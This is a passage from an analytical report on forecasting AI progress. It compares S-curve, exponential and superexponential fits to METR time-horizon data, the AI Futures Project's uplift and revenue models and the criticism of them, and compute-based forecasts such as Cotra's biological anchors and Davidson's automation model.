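The number of techniques that have not yet begun to level off falls from roughly three to two to one, and the doubling time lengthens at each step. The researchers acknowledge that the growth rate falls in this phase, though they still describe the growth as exponential. In METR's record, by contrast, doubling times are shorter for later models.

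Growth can accelerate in the model fitted to the data, because reasoning enters as 1 + γ₂r and has no effect until it is introduced. The theorem assumes that every technique grows at full speed from the start. It proves that a chain of S-curves can keep rising until the last one starts to level off, but it can't explain why the doubling time would get shorter.

### What the reported errors measure

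The paper compares five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and METR's horizons. The errors must be in minutes squared, since no horizon in the data reached three hours. Their square roots, shown in the table, are in minutes.

| Curve | Parameters | Mean squared error | Square root, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 3 | 27.37 | 5 |
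| Base × reasoning, S-curves | 6 | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 2 | 339.93 | 18 |
| Base × reasoning, flexible splines | 14 | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | 6 | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error, but it's the only one of the five models that the researchers chose by minimising that error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, and the three base-and-reasoning models are meant to predict passes and failures. The last row shows how much this matters. The base-and-reasoning model with exponentials becomes METR's plain exponential when γ₂ is zero, so it could never do worse if both minimised the same error, yet its error is more than eight times as large as METR's.

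Scoring errors in minutes also gives early models almost no weight. The S-curve with a ceiling of 215 minutes gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 15 seconds. METR measured 5.4 minutes, more than 20 times as long, yet this miss adds only 27 to the sum of squared errors. The same curve gives Grok 4 a horizon of 122 minutes when METR measured 109, and this 12% error adds about 170. In logarithms, the GPT-4 miss would count more than 700 times as much as the Grok 4 miss. The right scale depends on what the forecaster wants to know. A forecaster who cares only about the next hour of progress could reasonably give recent models more weight, but a theory of how AI has grown since 2019 should not be wrong by a factor of 20 for GPT-4.

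All five errors are also in-sample, meaning that the researchers judged each curve on the same 15 points they used to fit it. They list this as a limitation, along with the extra parameters in their models, and say the comparison between differently fitted curves isn't fair.

### The ceiling and the models that came after

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its public chart on 19 December 2025, nearly seven weeks before the preprint, but the model isn't among the preprint's 15. METR estimated its time horizon on the original task suite at 289 minutes, well above the implied ceiling. The interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, though, so the true horizon could have been below the ceiling.

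Claude Opus 4.6 came out at about the same time as the preprint, and its 12-hour horizon is more than three times the ceiling. Part of the gap comes from the switch to Time Horizon 1.1, on which METR (2026) found horizons up to 55% longer for recent models. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives about five and a half hours, which is close to the bottom of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3 hours) and less than half of the central estimate. The single S-curve's ceiling is therefore very probably too low.

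The base-and-reasoning model allows for more growth. Its projections resemble METR's long trend until mid-2026, and that trend reaches about four and a half hours on 6 June 2026. In the model, reasoning is then halfway to its maximum, so the final time horizon would be roughly twice as long, at about nine hours on the old suite or up to 14 on the new one. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that range four months before the model's projected inflection point for reasoning. The comparison cannot go much further because METR's test has a 16-hour limit.

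Astral Codex Ten puts the paper first in a list of premature predictions of levelling off, ahead of official forecasts that solar power installations were about to slow. The mockery is a little one-sided, because the long exponential did badly too. A doubling time of 196 days, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, gives a horizon of about 230 minutes for early February 2026, and the S-curve gives 190. The measured horizon was 720 minutes, so both were far too low, and the difference between them was small compared with the error they shared. Any forecast that left out the recent acceleration failed in February, but the S-curve also predicted a slowdown when growth was speeding up.

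The time scale does not fully explain the acceleration. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time, so going from three minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A forecaster might therefore have expected horizons to grow more slowly once the best models passed 30 minutes, but on the newer suite they rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 100 days.

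Other measures also show no levelling off. METR studied Anthropic's internal work in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company's models have gained on a combined benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). Steady exponential progress would leave that rate unchanged, and levelling off would lower it. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added that measuring them was becoming harder.

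Data on real work give the S-curve stronger support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026. The 50% horizon for that work may thus still be below three and a half hours, where the fitted ceiling lies. But that success rate was up from 23% in March, and the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. On the fitted S-curve, the horizon would have grown by only about 8% in those seven months. Naam's figures from the same company also point to slower growth rather than an end to growth. OpenAI's two readings can't show whether progress is slowing.

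### A fragile forecast on both sides

Ge and colleagues presented the S-curve "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not as a forecast to rely on. They wrote that continued exponential growth and a plateau were both plausible. Later models can therefore exceed the paper's fitted ceiling without undermining the paper's main complaint, which is that METR mostly presented one of several futures consistent with its data. The conference version also calls for stricter ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

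The reply is partly right. Curves that fit the record about equally well diverge within a year or two, which "horizons double every seven months" does not show. However, a rival curve shows that a forecast is fragile only if the curve is itself credible. This one fits only if the early models are ignored, and it was already below a published measurement on the day it appeared. The paper's abstract and conference title also go further than "plausible", since both deny that capabilities are growing exponentially.

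Their idea that reasoning is a separate technique which changed the trend has held up better than their curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curve shapes on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and scored it on its predictions for the following six months, which avoids the in-sample problem. On three of the measures, including METR's horizon, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning brought a one-off jump and then progress about two to three times as fast.

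Two details limit this result. None of the eight shapes levels off towards a ceiling, so the test did not compare them with an S-curve. The three measures that sped up also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train on the results. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. A technique can therefore improve some skills sharply while others continue at their previous rate.

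### Forecasting the next breakthrough

If growth is a chain of techniques, the forecaster has to estimate how often new ones arrive and how much each is worth. Suppose that each breakthrough multiplies the time horizon by m and that λ of them arrive in an average year. The long-run growth rate is then

$$g = \lambda \ln m$$

and the number needed to get from today's horizon H₀ to the threshold H\* is

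$$n=\frac{\ln(H^*/H_0)}{\ln m}$$

With arrivals at random moments, the expected wait is n/λ years and its standard deviation is √n/λ.

On METR's long trend, the time horizon doubles every 196 days, which is the same as growing 13-fold every two years. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes a factor of 167, or about two such steps. If progress is smooth, this takes four years. If it comes from two random breakthroughs, each multiplying the horizon by 13 and arriving once every two years on average, the expected wait is also four years, but the 80% interval runs from about one year to nearly eight. If it comes from eight smaller advances, each nearly doubling the horizon and arriving twice a year on average, the interval narrows to between 2.3 and 5.9 years. These figures are illustrative and assume that each advance takes effect at once.

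The average growth rate is the same in all three cases, but they differ in how unevenly progress arrives. Ge and colleagues weaken their own pessimistic case by noting that base ability and reasoning ability could each be divided into data, training methods, network design and other parts. With more parts, a forecast depends less on any one of them, and the chain comes closer to a dependable trend. In their two-part model, future progress depends on a single successor to reasoning. They say that judging whether one will come requires knowledge of the field, and they leave the question to others.

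Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who think they lack such knowledge default to Lindy's law, which says to expect a process to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. After t years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is s/(t+s). Dating the current era of AI from 2019 and writing in 2026, the blog gets a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The answer depends on which process the forecaster applies the rule to. Reasoning models date from September 2024, so in December 2026 the same rule gives a 47% chance that their run of rapid gains ends within two years. The overall trend would end with that run only if nothing were ready to take over, and there has been only one clear handover since 2019 from which to judge how likely that is.

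## The view that progress speeds up: superexponential trends and AI doing AI research

Forecasters who expect progress to accelerate think AI will help find the next techniques. In the formula g = λ ln m, AI that does research raises λ, the number of breakthroughs per year, and each breakthrough produces AI that can raise it again. Many of these forecasters also think the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially without this help, because each doubling takes less progress in the underlying AI than the one before. The two claims are separate, and Kwa's simple model of the automation fraction includes the feedback loop but no superexponential horizon.

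Both claims depend on a capability ceiling far above human level, because otherwise the acceleration would stop before it mattered much. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, has worked out this view in the most detail. Its argument starts with what a time horizon measures.

### Why AI that beats people would have an unbounded horizon

A task's length is the time people need for it, so the horizon measures AI relative to people, not on an absolute scale of difficulty. As Kwa and colleagues noted, an AI that succeeded at least 80% of the time on every task people can do, whatever its length, would have an infinite 80% horizon. If building that AI takes a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must become infinite at that amount, which an exponential curve never does. AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines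 model* develops this into the main argument for a superexponential horizon.

Lifland, who wrote that part of the response, adds that the AI must finish a task as quickly as a typical human specialist would and use no more than a proportionate share of the company's compute. Longer tasks therefore come with more time and compute, so the AI's success rate might rise with length. It might also fall with length but level off above 80%, which still makes the horizon infinite. The horizon is finite only if the success rate drops below 80% at some enormous length, which Lifland thinks is much less likely but doesn't rule out.

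A thought experiment suggests that this takes less superhuman skill than it seems to. Imagine the company's own programmers working 100 times faster. On a task where a programmer at normal speed has a 2% chance of success, the faster one has time for 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 0.87$$

With a millionfold speed-up, a 1.6-in-a-million chance of success per attempt is enough for an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. A fast enough AI could therefore have an infinite horizon even if AI could never think better than a good engineer. However, the programmer has to recognise which attempt succeeded, which may be the hardest part of a long research project.

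This argument determines where the curve ends but not its shape before then. Lifland accepts that the horizon could conceivably double steadily until just before the critical level and then shoot up. But he expects growth to speed up earlier because of the skills that long tasks need. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, which comes in many unrelated kinds. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning, division of work and correction of mistakes, which a worker uses repeatedly at every level of a project. Closely related skills tend to improve together, so doublings at long horizons should be easier.

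Lifland guessed from his own coding experience that the effect becomes substantial at horizons between weeks and months. METR's current test can't measure horizons that long, so its data can't yet confirm or refute his guess.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned against reading the recent shortening of doubling times, which Greenblatt (2025) also found in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, as the start of a superexponential curve. Progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including some that nobody expected to be superexponential. In 2024 companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, and they couldn't keep multiplying the compute they spent on it once it took up most of their training compute. He therefore thought the rate of progress would fall back towards its long-run average. METR's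 later estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up counts against the slowdown he expected, but it is equally compatible with superexponential growth in time horizons, a feedback loop or another new technique.

### How much easier each doubling gets

The project condenses the argument into a parameter called the doubling-difficulty growth factor, d. If the next doubling of the horizon takes τ orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, the one after takes dτ, the next d²τ, and so on. The total for n doublings is

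$$R_n=\tau\left(1+d+d^2+\dots+d^{\,n-1}\right)=\tau\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

When d is 1, every doubling is equally hard and growth is exponential. Successive doublings get harder when d is above 1 and easier when d is below 1. If d is below 1, infinitely many doublings require a total of only τ/(1−d).

If effective compute grows steadily, the same formula works in months, with the first doubling time in place of τ. The illustrative table below gives the months until arrival for a five-hour starting horizon and a first doubling time of six months, which is close to the project's estimate in late 2025.

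| d | One working year (2,000 hours) | 100 working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 30 | 37 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| 0.92 | 39 | 54 | 75 |
| 1.00 | 52 | 92 | never |
| 1.05 | 63 | 133 | never |

Changing d from 0.9 to 1 delays arrival by 16 months if the threshold is one working year, and by 44 months if it is 100 years. The threshold also matters more when d is higher. Raising it a hundredfold delays arrival by one year when d is 0.9, more than three years when d is 1, and almost six when d is 1.05.

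Lifland estimated d by judging how hard different doublings would be, before he looked at what his answers implied. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing the one-to-four-week step with the step from one year to four years gave about 0.7. He settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fits past data poorly. He regards these intuitions as fairly weak evidence, but there is little other evidence.

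### titotal's criticism of the earlier curve

This curve first attracted wide attention through AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. The supporting *Timelines Forecast* predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder", AI that could do a company's coding work at 30 times the speed of its best engineer. The simpler of its two methods extrapolated METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes. In 45% of the simulations d was 0.9, and the median first doubling took 4.5 months.

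A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique that June. With these settings, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/(1−0.9) = 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold. An AI that began with a horizon of one nanosecond and had to reach a trillion years would still do so in under 45 months. A Reddit user tested this by rerunning the simulation with 15 nanoseconds in place of 15 minutes. The median date for a superhuman coder moved later, to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

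titotal also showed how little the data constrain the choice of curve. Of two curves with three parameters each, both fitted METR's 11 data points closely and both grew faster than exponentially. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The curve that the forecast actually used, with its median settings and the speed-up from AI research included, matched the historical horizons badly. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had put the speed-up from AI tools at between 3% and 30%.

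The AI Futures Notes reply accepts part of this criticism. A bug in the code that interpolated research speed-ups had caused most of the poor fit to the past, and fixing it moved the median date by nine months. After the team fixed all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found, the median from Lifland's version of the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

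The reply argues that the 15-nanosecond test is wrong to lower the starting horizon and leave the first doubling time unchanged. If doublings get easier as AI gets more capable, a much weaker AI should have a much longer doubling time, and the whole curve should shift to the right. This is a reasonable defence of the formula. It also means that the forecast depends on how well the modellers know the present doubling time and d, because the time until the horizon becomes infinite is the doubling time divided by 1−d. At a d of 0.9, a one-month error in the doubling time changes the result by ten months. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, raising d from 0.9 to 0.92 changes it from 45 months to 56.

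The two sides mostly agree about the data. The project's members accept that many curves fit METR's points and that the recent speed-up is weak evidence for a superexponential. They rely on the conceptual arguments, and after rethinking them they said they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance. The corrected dates are later mainly because the team fixed the research speed-ups and other parts of the model, even though the team became more confident in superexponential growth.

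### Inside the AI Futures Model

The project replaced the AI 2027 calculation with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. In the new model, people, AI and experiments produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute and make the next AI more capable. That AI then does more of the research. Two milestones divide the results into stages, but the same equations apply throughout.

**Automating coding.** The model counts the Automated Coder milestone as reached when AI, using 5% of a leading company's compute, could replace every human coder and the project would still move at least as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The modellers use d to extend the time horizon to the length they think this would need, which gives the effective compute required. The model then works out when a leading company will have that much, allowing for growth in chips and staff and for help from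 AI along the way.

Help from AI brings forward the forecast date of a superhuman coder much less in the newer model than in the AI 2027 model, which left out diminishing returns. The AI 2027 model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. In the newer model, each improvement makes the next harder to find, and a shortage of compute for experiments also holds back AI coders. With every parameter at its median, the original AI 2027 calculation gave a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the newer model gives December 2031. Of the five-year difference, about two years come from the weaker effect of early automation, one from counting experiment compute, and the rest from slower growth in inputs and new parameter estimates.

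**Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. Once AI writes all the code, a company can set up far more experiments than it has the compute to run, so the value of each experiment matters more. Lifland's median estimate was that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median one, which he later raised to 4. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human. How long the stage lasts depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is fully automated and on how quickly it improves with effective compute. The project estimated the rate of improvement from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

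The model extends this scale beyond the human range, where there are no data. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment, then a researcher nine standard deviations above would get 3.7³, or about 50, times as much, though nobody knows whether experiments that good exist.

After the Superhuman AI Researcher, AI does all the research and human staff no longer limit its speed. If AI's research taste then improves faster than good ideas run out, each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes less time than the last, even with no extra compute or better coding. The project calls this a taste-only singularity. It doesn't happen at the median settings, where each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model, where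 each takes about 30% less time than the last. Growth in compute adds to progress in every case, so even simulations without a taste-only singularity often reach superintelligence, though more slowly.

The capability ceiling matters mainly in this last stage, when growth flattens near the limits of intelligence. In the model, superintelligence is AI whose lead over the best humans at almost all mental work is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The modellers found that the limits usually make little difference to when AI reaches that level, because they assumed the limits lie well above it. None of the historical data in the model could reveal a ceiling at, say, the level of the best humans.

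Kokotajlo gave a more direct reason for expecting no low ceiling, which was that AI had overcome one supposed limitation after another over ten years. He took two current limitations seriously: present systems don't learn continually on the job as people do, and they need far more data than people to learn. Even so, he thought that large numbers of today's kind of AI, trained on longer and more varied tasks, might automate nearly all AI research without either being solved. That would speed up research and help researchers find new methods soon afterwards. On this argument, a ceiling for current methods causes a delay only if it lies below the level needed to automate AI research, which is much lower than the level needed to match people at everything.

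The first stage was the weakest part of the December model. METR's Thomas Kwa, who had studied the model and its 33 parameters, found that changing d alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This range is much wider than the one in the table above, probably because a higher d also pushes the AI's need for effective compute past about 2030, when compute growth slows in the model. The requirement then takes longer to meet, and weaker AI gives researchers less help in the meantime. In a milder test with his own settings, Kokotajlo found that switching to a plain exponential delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used a four-month doubling time, it arrived in 2030.

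Kwa suspected that nobody could estimate d precisely, because the time horizon is too poorly defined at great lengths. His own eight-parameter model doesn't use the horizon, and in most of its simulations the output of AI research is still between 300 and 3,000 times as high by 2035. This result strongly supports the feedback loop because it requires neither an infinite horizon nor superhuman research taste, although it assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving. The forecast of fast progress is therefore more robust than the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder.

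### Uplift and revenue as anchors

By August 2026 the project had come to a similar view of the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to vastly different predictions. They kept the horizon as one way to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, and added two others.

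The modellers trust coding uplift most, meaning how much AI raises the productivity of software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate today's uplift and how fast it is growing, then use the model to infer the capability at which AI could do all the coding. An uplift threshold is easier to judge than a horizon threshold. Kokotajlo's candidates for the horizon were more than ten doublings apart, while uplift thresholds of 10x and 100x are only about 3.3 doublings apart.

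The other new anchor is revenue. The team fitted an exponential curve linking the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The team then guessed a company's revenue when it first built an Automated Coder, and used the curve to estimate the capability needed. Linking revenue to capability, not just to time, lets the forecast respond if chip supply slows or AI starts to speed up research.

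Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the team expected this to slow and used current growth of five to seven times a year. At that pace, guessing a revenue threshold ten times too low makes the forecast 14 to 17 months too early. The project had earlier tried a cruder version with no model of capability. It extrapolated the revenue of a frontier AI company, about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That's comparable to the output of the world economy, so the trend has to break at some point, but the calculation can't be used to predict when.

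Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors gave him almost the same date, since he had guessed the parameters without working out the results. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but one person chose all the inputs, and all three anchors feed into the same model with the same projections of compute and staff. An error in those projections would move all three dates together.

### The three-parameter uplift model

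Lifland and colleagues also offer a much simpler calculation, which they consider the best simple way to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means no help, so uplift minus one is the part that AI contributes.

There is a deeper reason for this choice, which links it to the S-curves in Kwa's model. Since uplift is 1/(1−f), where f is the automation fraction,

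$$\text{uplift}-1=\frac{f}{1-f}$$

Under Kwa's logistic curve for automation, uplift minus one equals (E/E_half)^v, where E is effective compute and E_half is the level at which AI does half the work. If E grows at a steady rate, uplift minus one grows exponentially, even as f, the share of the work done by AI, levels off towards 100%. On this simple account, an uplift of 20x means that AI does 95% of the work.

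The time until arrival depends on today's uplift U₀, the uplift U\* that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and the doubling time D of uplift minus one:

$$T=D\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for today's uplift, 20x for the threshold and five months for the doubling time. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, counting from the post's date of 16 August 2026. The next table varies one parameter at a time and keeps the other two at his medians.

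| Change | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |
| Threshold 10x | 16 | December 2027 |
| Threshold 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The threshold affects the forecast date least. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median uplift in the full AI Futures Model, delays the date by only three and a half months. The time remaining is proportional to the doubling time, so a 10% error in the doubling time shifts the date by about two months. Today's uplift matters most when it is small. Lowering it from 2x to 1.5x adds one doubling, but lowering it from 1.5x to 1.04x adds another 3.6, because the quantity that doubles is uplift minus one, which falls from 0.5 to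 0.04.

Today's uplift is also hard to measure. METR's study of software developers found between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x is a judgement between these figures, and the two ends of the range give forecast dates more than two and a half years apart.

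The doubling time depends heavily on the same surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The last survey came after Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's usual trend, and correcting for that gave a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five because researchers he respects thought the true doubling time was longer. If staff always exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor, the starting point is wrong but the doubling time is still right. If their exaggeration has grown along with their enthusiasm, the doubling time is also too short.

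If people always had to do 5% of the work, uplift could never exceed 20x, however quickly AI improved. The full model avoids this ceiling because its automation curve levels off slightly above 100%, so uplift grows faster as AI nears the last tasks. The simple version leaves out that late speed-up and any change in the growth of effective compute, including the extra growth from AI doing research.

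Later evidence suggests that this feedback was already stronger than the project had thought. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's study at Anthropic that AI was speeding up the company's overall progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given this less than a 4% chance. This result supports the view that progress speeds up, but it also shows that the model's range of outcomes was too narrow. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work, however, suggests slower gains on real tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought some people were overreacting, since small differences in how fast progress accelerates greatly change the forecast date.

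## The view that inputs set the limit: compute, money and the size of the requirement

New techniques and automated researchers both need chips, which cost money. A fourth group of forecasters therefore starts by estimating how much effective compute it would take to train transformative AI and when a developer could first afford that much. This method has no separate term for a capability ceiling, which appears instead as a compute requirement so large that nobody ever meets it.

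The basic condition for arrival is

$$A(t)\times P(t)\times S(t)\;\ge\;R$$

Here R is the requirement, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training would take with the algorithms of some base year. A is the factor by which algorithms have improved since then, P is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and S is the number of dollars the developer spends on its largest training run.

The best argument for this view is that growth in training compute has to slow, and that forecasters can estimate roughly when. By Epoch AI's figures, spending on training compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware has become 35% to 60% more cost-effective each year. Training runs have also become longer, so the compute in the largest runs has grown four- to five-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. If that cost kept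 growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $240 billion after seven years, which is 1% of a $24 trillion economy. Spending can't outgrow the economy for long after that, and the economy grows about 3% a year, so compute would then grow only about 1.5-fold a year. If developers can meet the compute requirement for transformative AI before the early 2030s, the forecast date is early, but a requirement a few factors of ten higher could take decades to meet.

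Sarma and colleagues count compute and capital investment among the forecasting inputs with predictive signal, since compute follows hardware economics and investors have their own money at stake. Forecasting from these inputs also relies on a large assumption, which in Open Philanthropy's account of one such model is that developers succeed by improving and scaling up today's approaches, with no new paradigm.

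### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, drew up the first detailed forecast of this kind in 2020. She announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that many of the numbers were still in flux. Nobody knew how much compute a transformative AI would need, so Cotra took estimates from biology. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) describes the six "anchors":

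| Anchor | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation that a person's brain does during childhood |
| Evolution | Computation that evolution used between the first animals with neurons and humans |
| Neural network, short, medium and long horizon (three anchors) | A model that needs about as much computation to run as a brain, with training data estimated from machine-learning results; the three differ in how much computation each data point takes |
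| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome, trained with a long horizon |

Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution for R, measured in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. It gave non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. She adjusted the low end because the lifetime anchor put some probability on amounts that developers had already used without producing transformative AI.

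The anchors got 90% of the total weight. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. This share works like a capability ceiling on current methods, because no amount of compute within the model's reach would be enough. If q is that share and F(t) is the chance that the compute is affordable by year t when one of the anchors is right, the forecast is

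$$P(\text{arrival by } t)=(1-q)\,F(t)$$

Epoch AI lists the results as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra gave 2050 as her own median. These figures reserve 10% for the possibility that no amount is enough. Dividing by 0.9 to remove that share raises the chance by 2050 to 52% and moves the median only a few years earlier. If the share, q, were above about 42%, however, the median would fall after 2100, even with the same growth rates. The median therefore becomes much more sensitive to q as q approaches a half.

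Cotra gave each factor on the supply side a growth rate and a cap.

| Factor | Rate | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Compute needed halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor | Differs by anchor |
| Hardware | 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, with prices halving every 2.5 years | 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years | 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which grows 3% a year |

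At these rates, spending reaches its cap in the late 2040s and hardware reaches its cap in the late 2070s. Cotra forecast algorithmic progress separately for each anchor because she thought researchers would have less room to lower a requirement that was already low.

### Moving a cap and moving a rate

The next table applies the published hardware and spending values to three possible requirements. The algorithm figures are illustrative, with the compute needed halving every 2.5 years from 2020 and algorithms improving at most a thousandfold. The largest economy is worth $24 trillion in 2025. Each row after the first changes only the assumptions listed in it.

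| Assumption | R = 10³² | R = 10³⁶ | R = 10⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2038 | 2055 | 2151 |
| Hardware prices halve every 3.5 years | 2040 | 2066 | 2151 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 2035 | 2055 | 2151 |
| Algorithms can improve a millionfold | 2038 | 2050 | 2066 |
| Both changes to algorithms | 2029 | 2039 | 2063 |
| Spending cap is 10% of GDP | 2038 | 2052 | 2078 |
| Hardware cap is ten times higher | 2038 | 2055 | 2085 |

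If the requirement is 10³², developers meet it before any input reaches its cap, so only the growth rates matter. At 10⁴⁰, the caps matter much more than the rates. Slower hardware progress makes no difference, because hardware reaches its cap long before arrival in 2151 either way, but a hardware cap ten times higher brings arrival forward by 66 years. The final stretch is slow because, once every other input has stopped growing, compute rises only with GDP, which takes 78 years to grow tenfold at 3% a year.

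Faster algorithmic progress alone doesn't change the date, because algorithms just reach their cap sooner. A higher cap brings the date forward by five years, and both changes together bring it forward by 16. A forecaster who updates the measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore also needs to consider how much further algorithms can improve.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* objects that Cotra entered the supply-side rates as single numbers, though she was as unsure of them as of the anchors, which made the final distribution too narrow. The critic also expected compute prices to keep halving every three to four years, as in the 2010s, and gave an 80% chance that the hardware milestones were too optimistic. A reader replied that a wider distribution also adds probability to early dates, so the objection is a reason to take arrival by 2030 more seriously. That reply has held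 up better than the criticism of the hardware trend.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tested the rates another way, using forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, 80 of them "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters' median forecasts were that hardware prices would halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years. With these inputs, Cotra's model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. That puts the median near 2090, about 40 years later than Cotra's own estimate.

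The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $50 million, so the superforecasters' figure was probably already too low when they gave it. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025, however, was somewhat high.

### Adding automated research

Cotra's growth rates do not depend on how capable AI becomes. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a compute-centric model in which AI speeds up the growth of its own inputs. Research effort improves software and hardware, with diminishing returns. People supply this effort at first, and AI supplies more of it as it automates a larger share of tasks.

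The main new parameter is the "effective FLOP gap", which is how much more effective compute is needed for AI that could do all cognitive tasks than for AI that could readily do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Davidson's best guess was 10,000-fold, with a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP for AI that could do all the tasks. Crossing that gap takes ten years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and less than four if it grows 12-fold a year.

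Partial automation further shortens the time to full automation. Davidson thought that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy would make AI research at least 1.3 times as fast, and perhaps 1.8 times. Faster research brings the next level of automation sooner, and investors spend more as they see the returns. In his simulations, AI's contribution to research cut the time from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5.

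If the final requirement stays the same, a wider gap means that AI becomes useful to researchers earlier, which brings full automation sooner. Davidson found that narrowing the gap enough to shorten the crossing by two years delayed full automation by three years.

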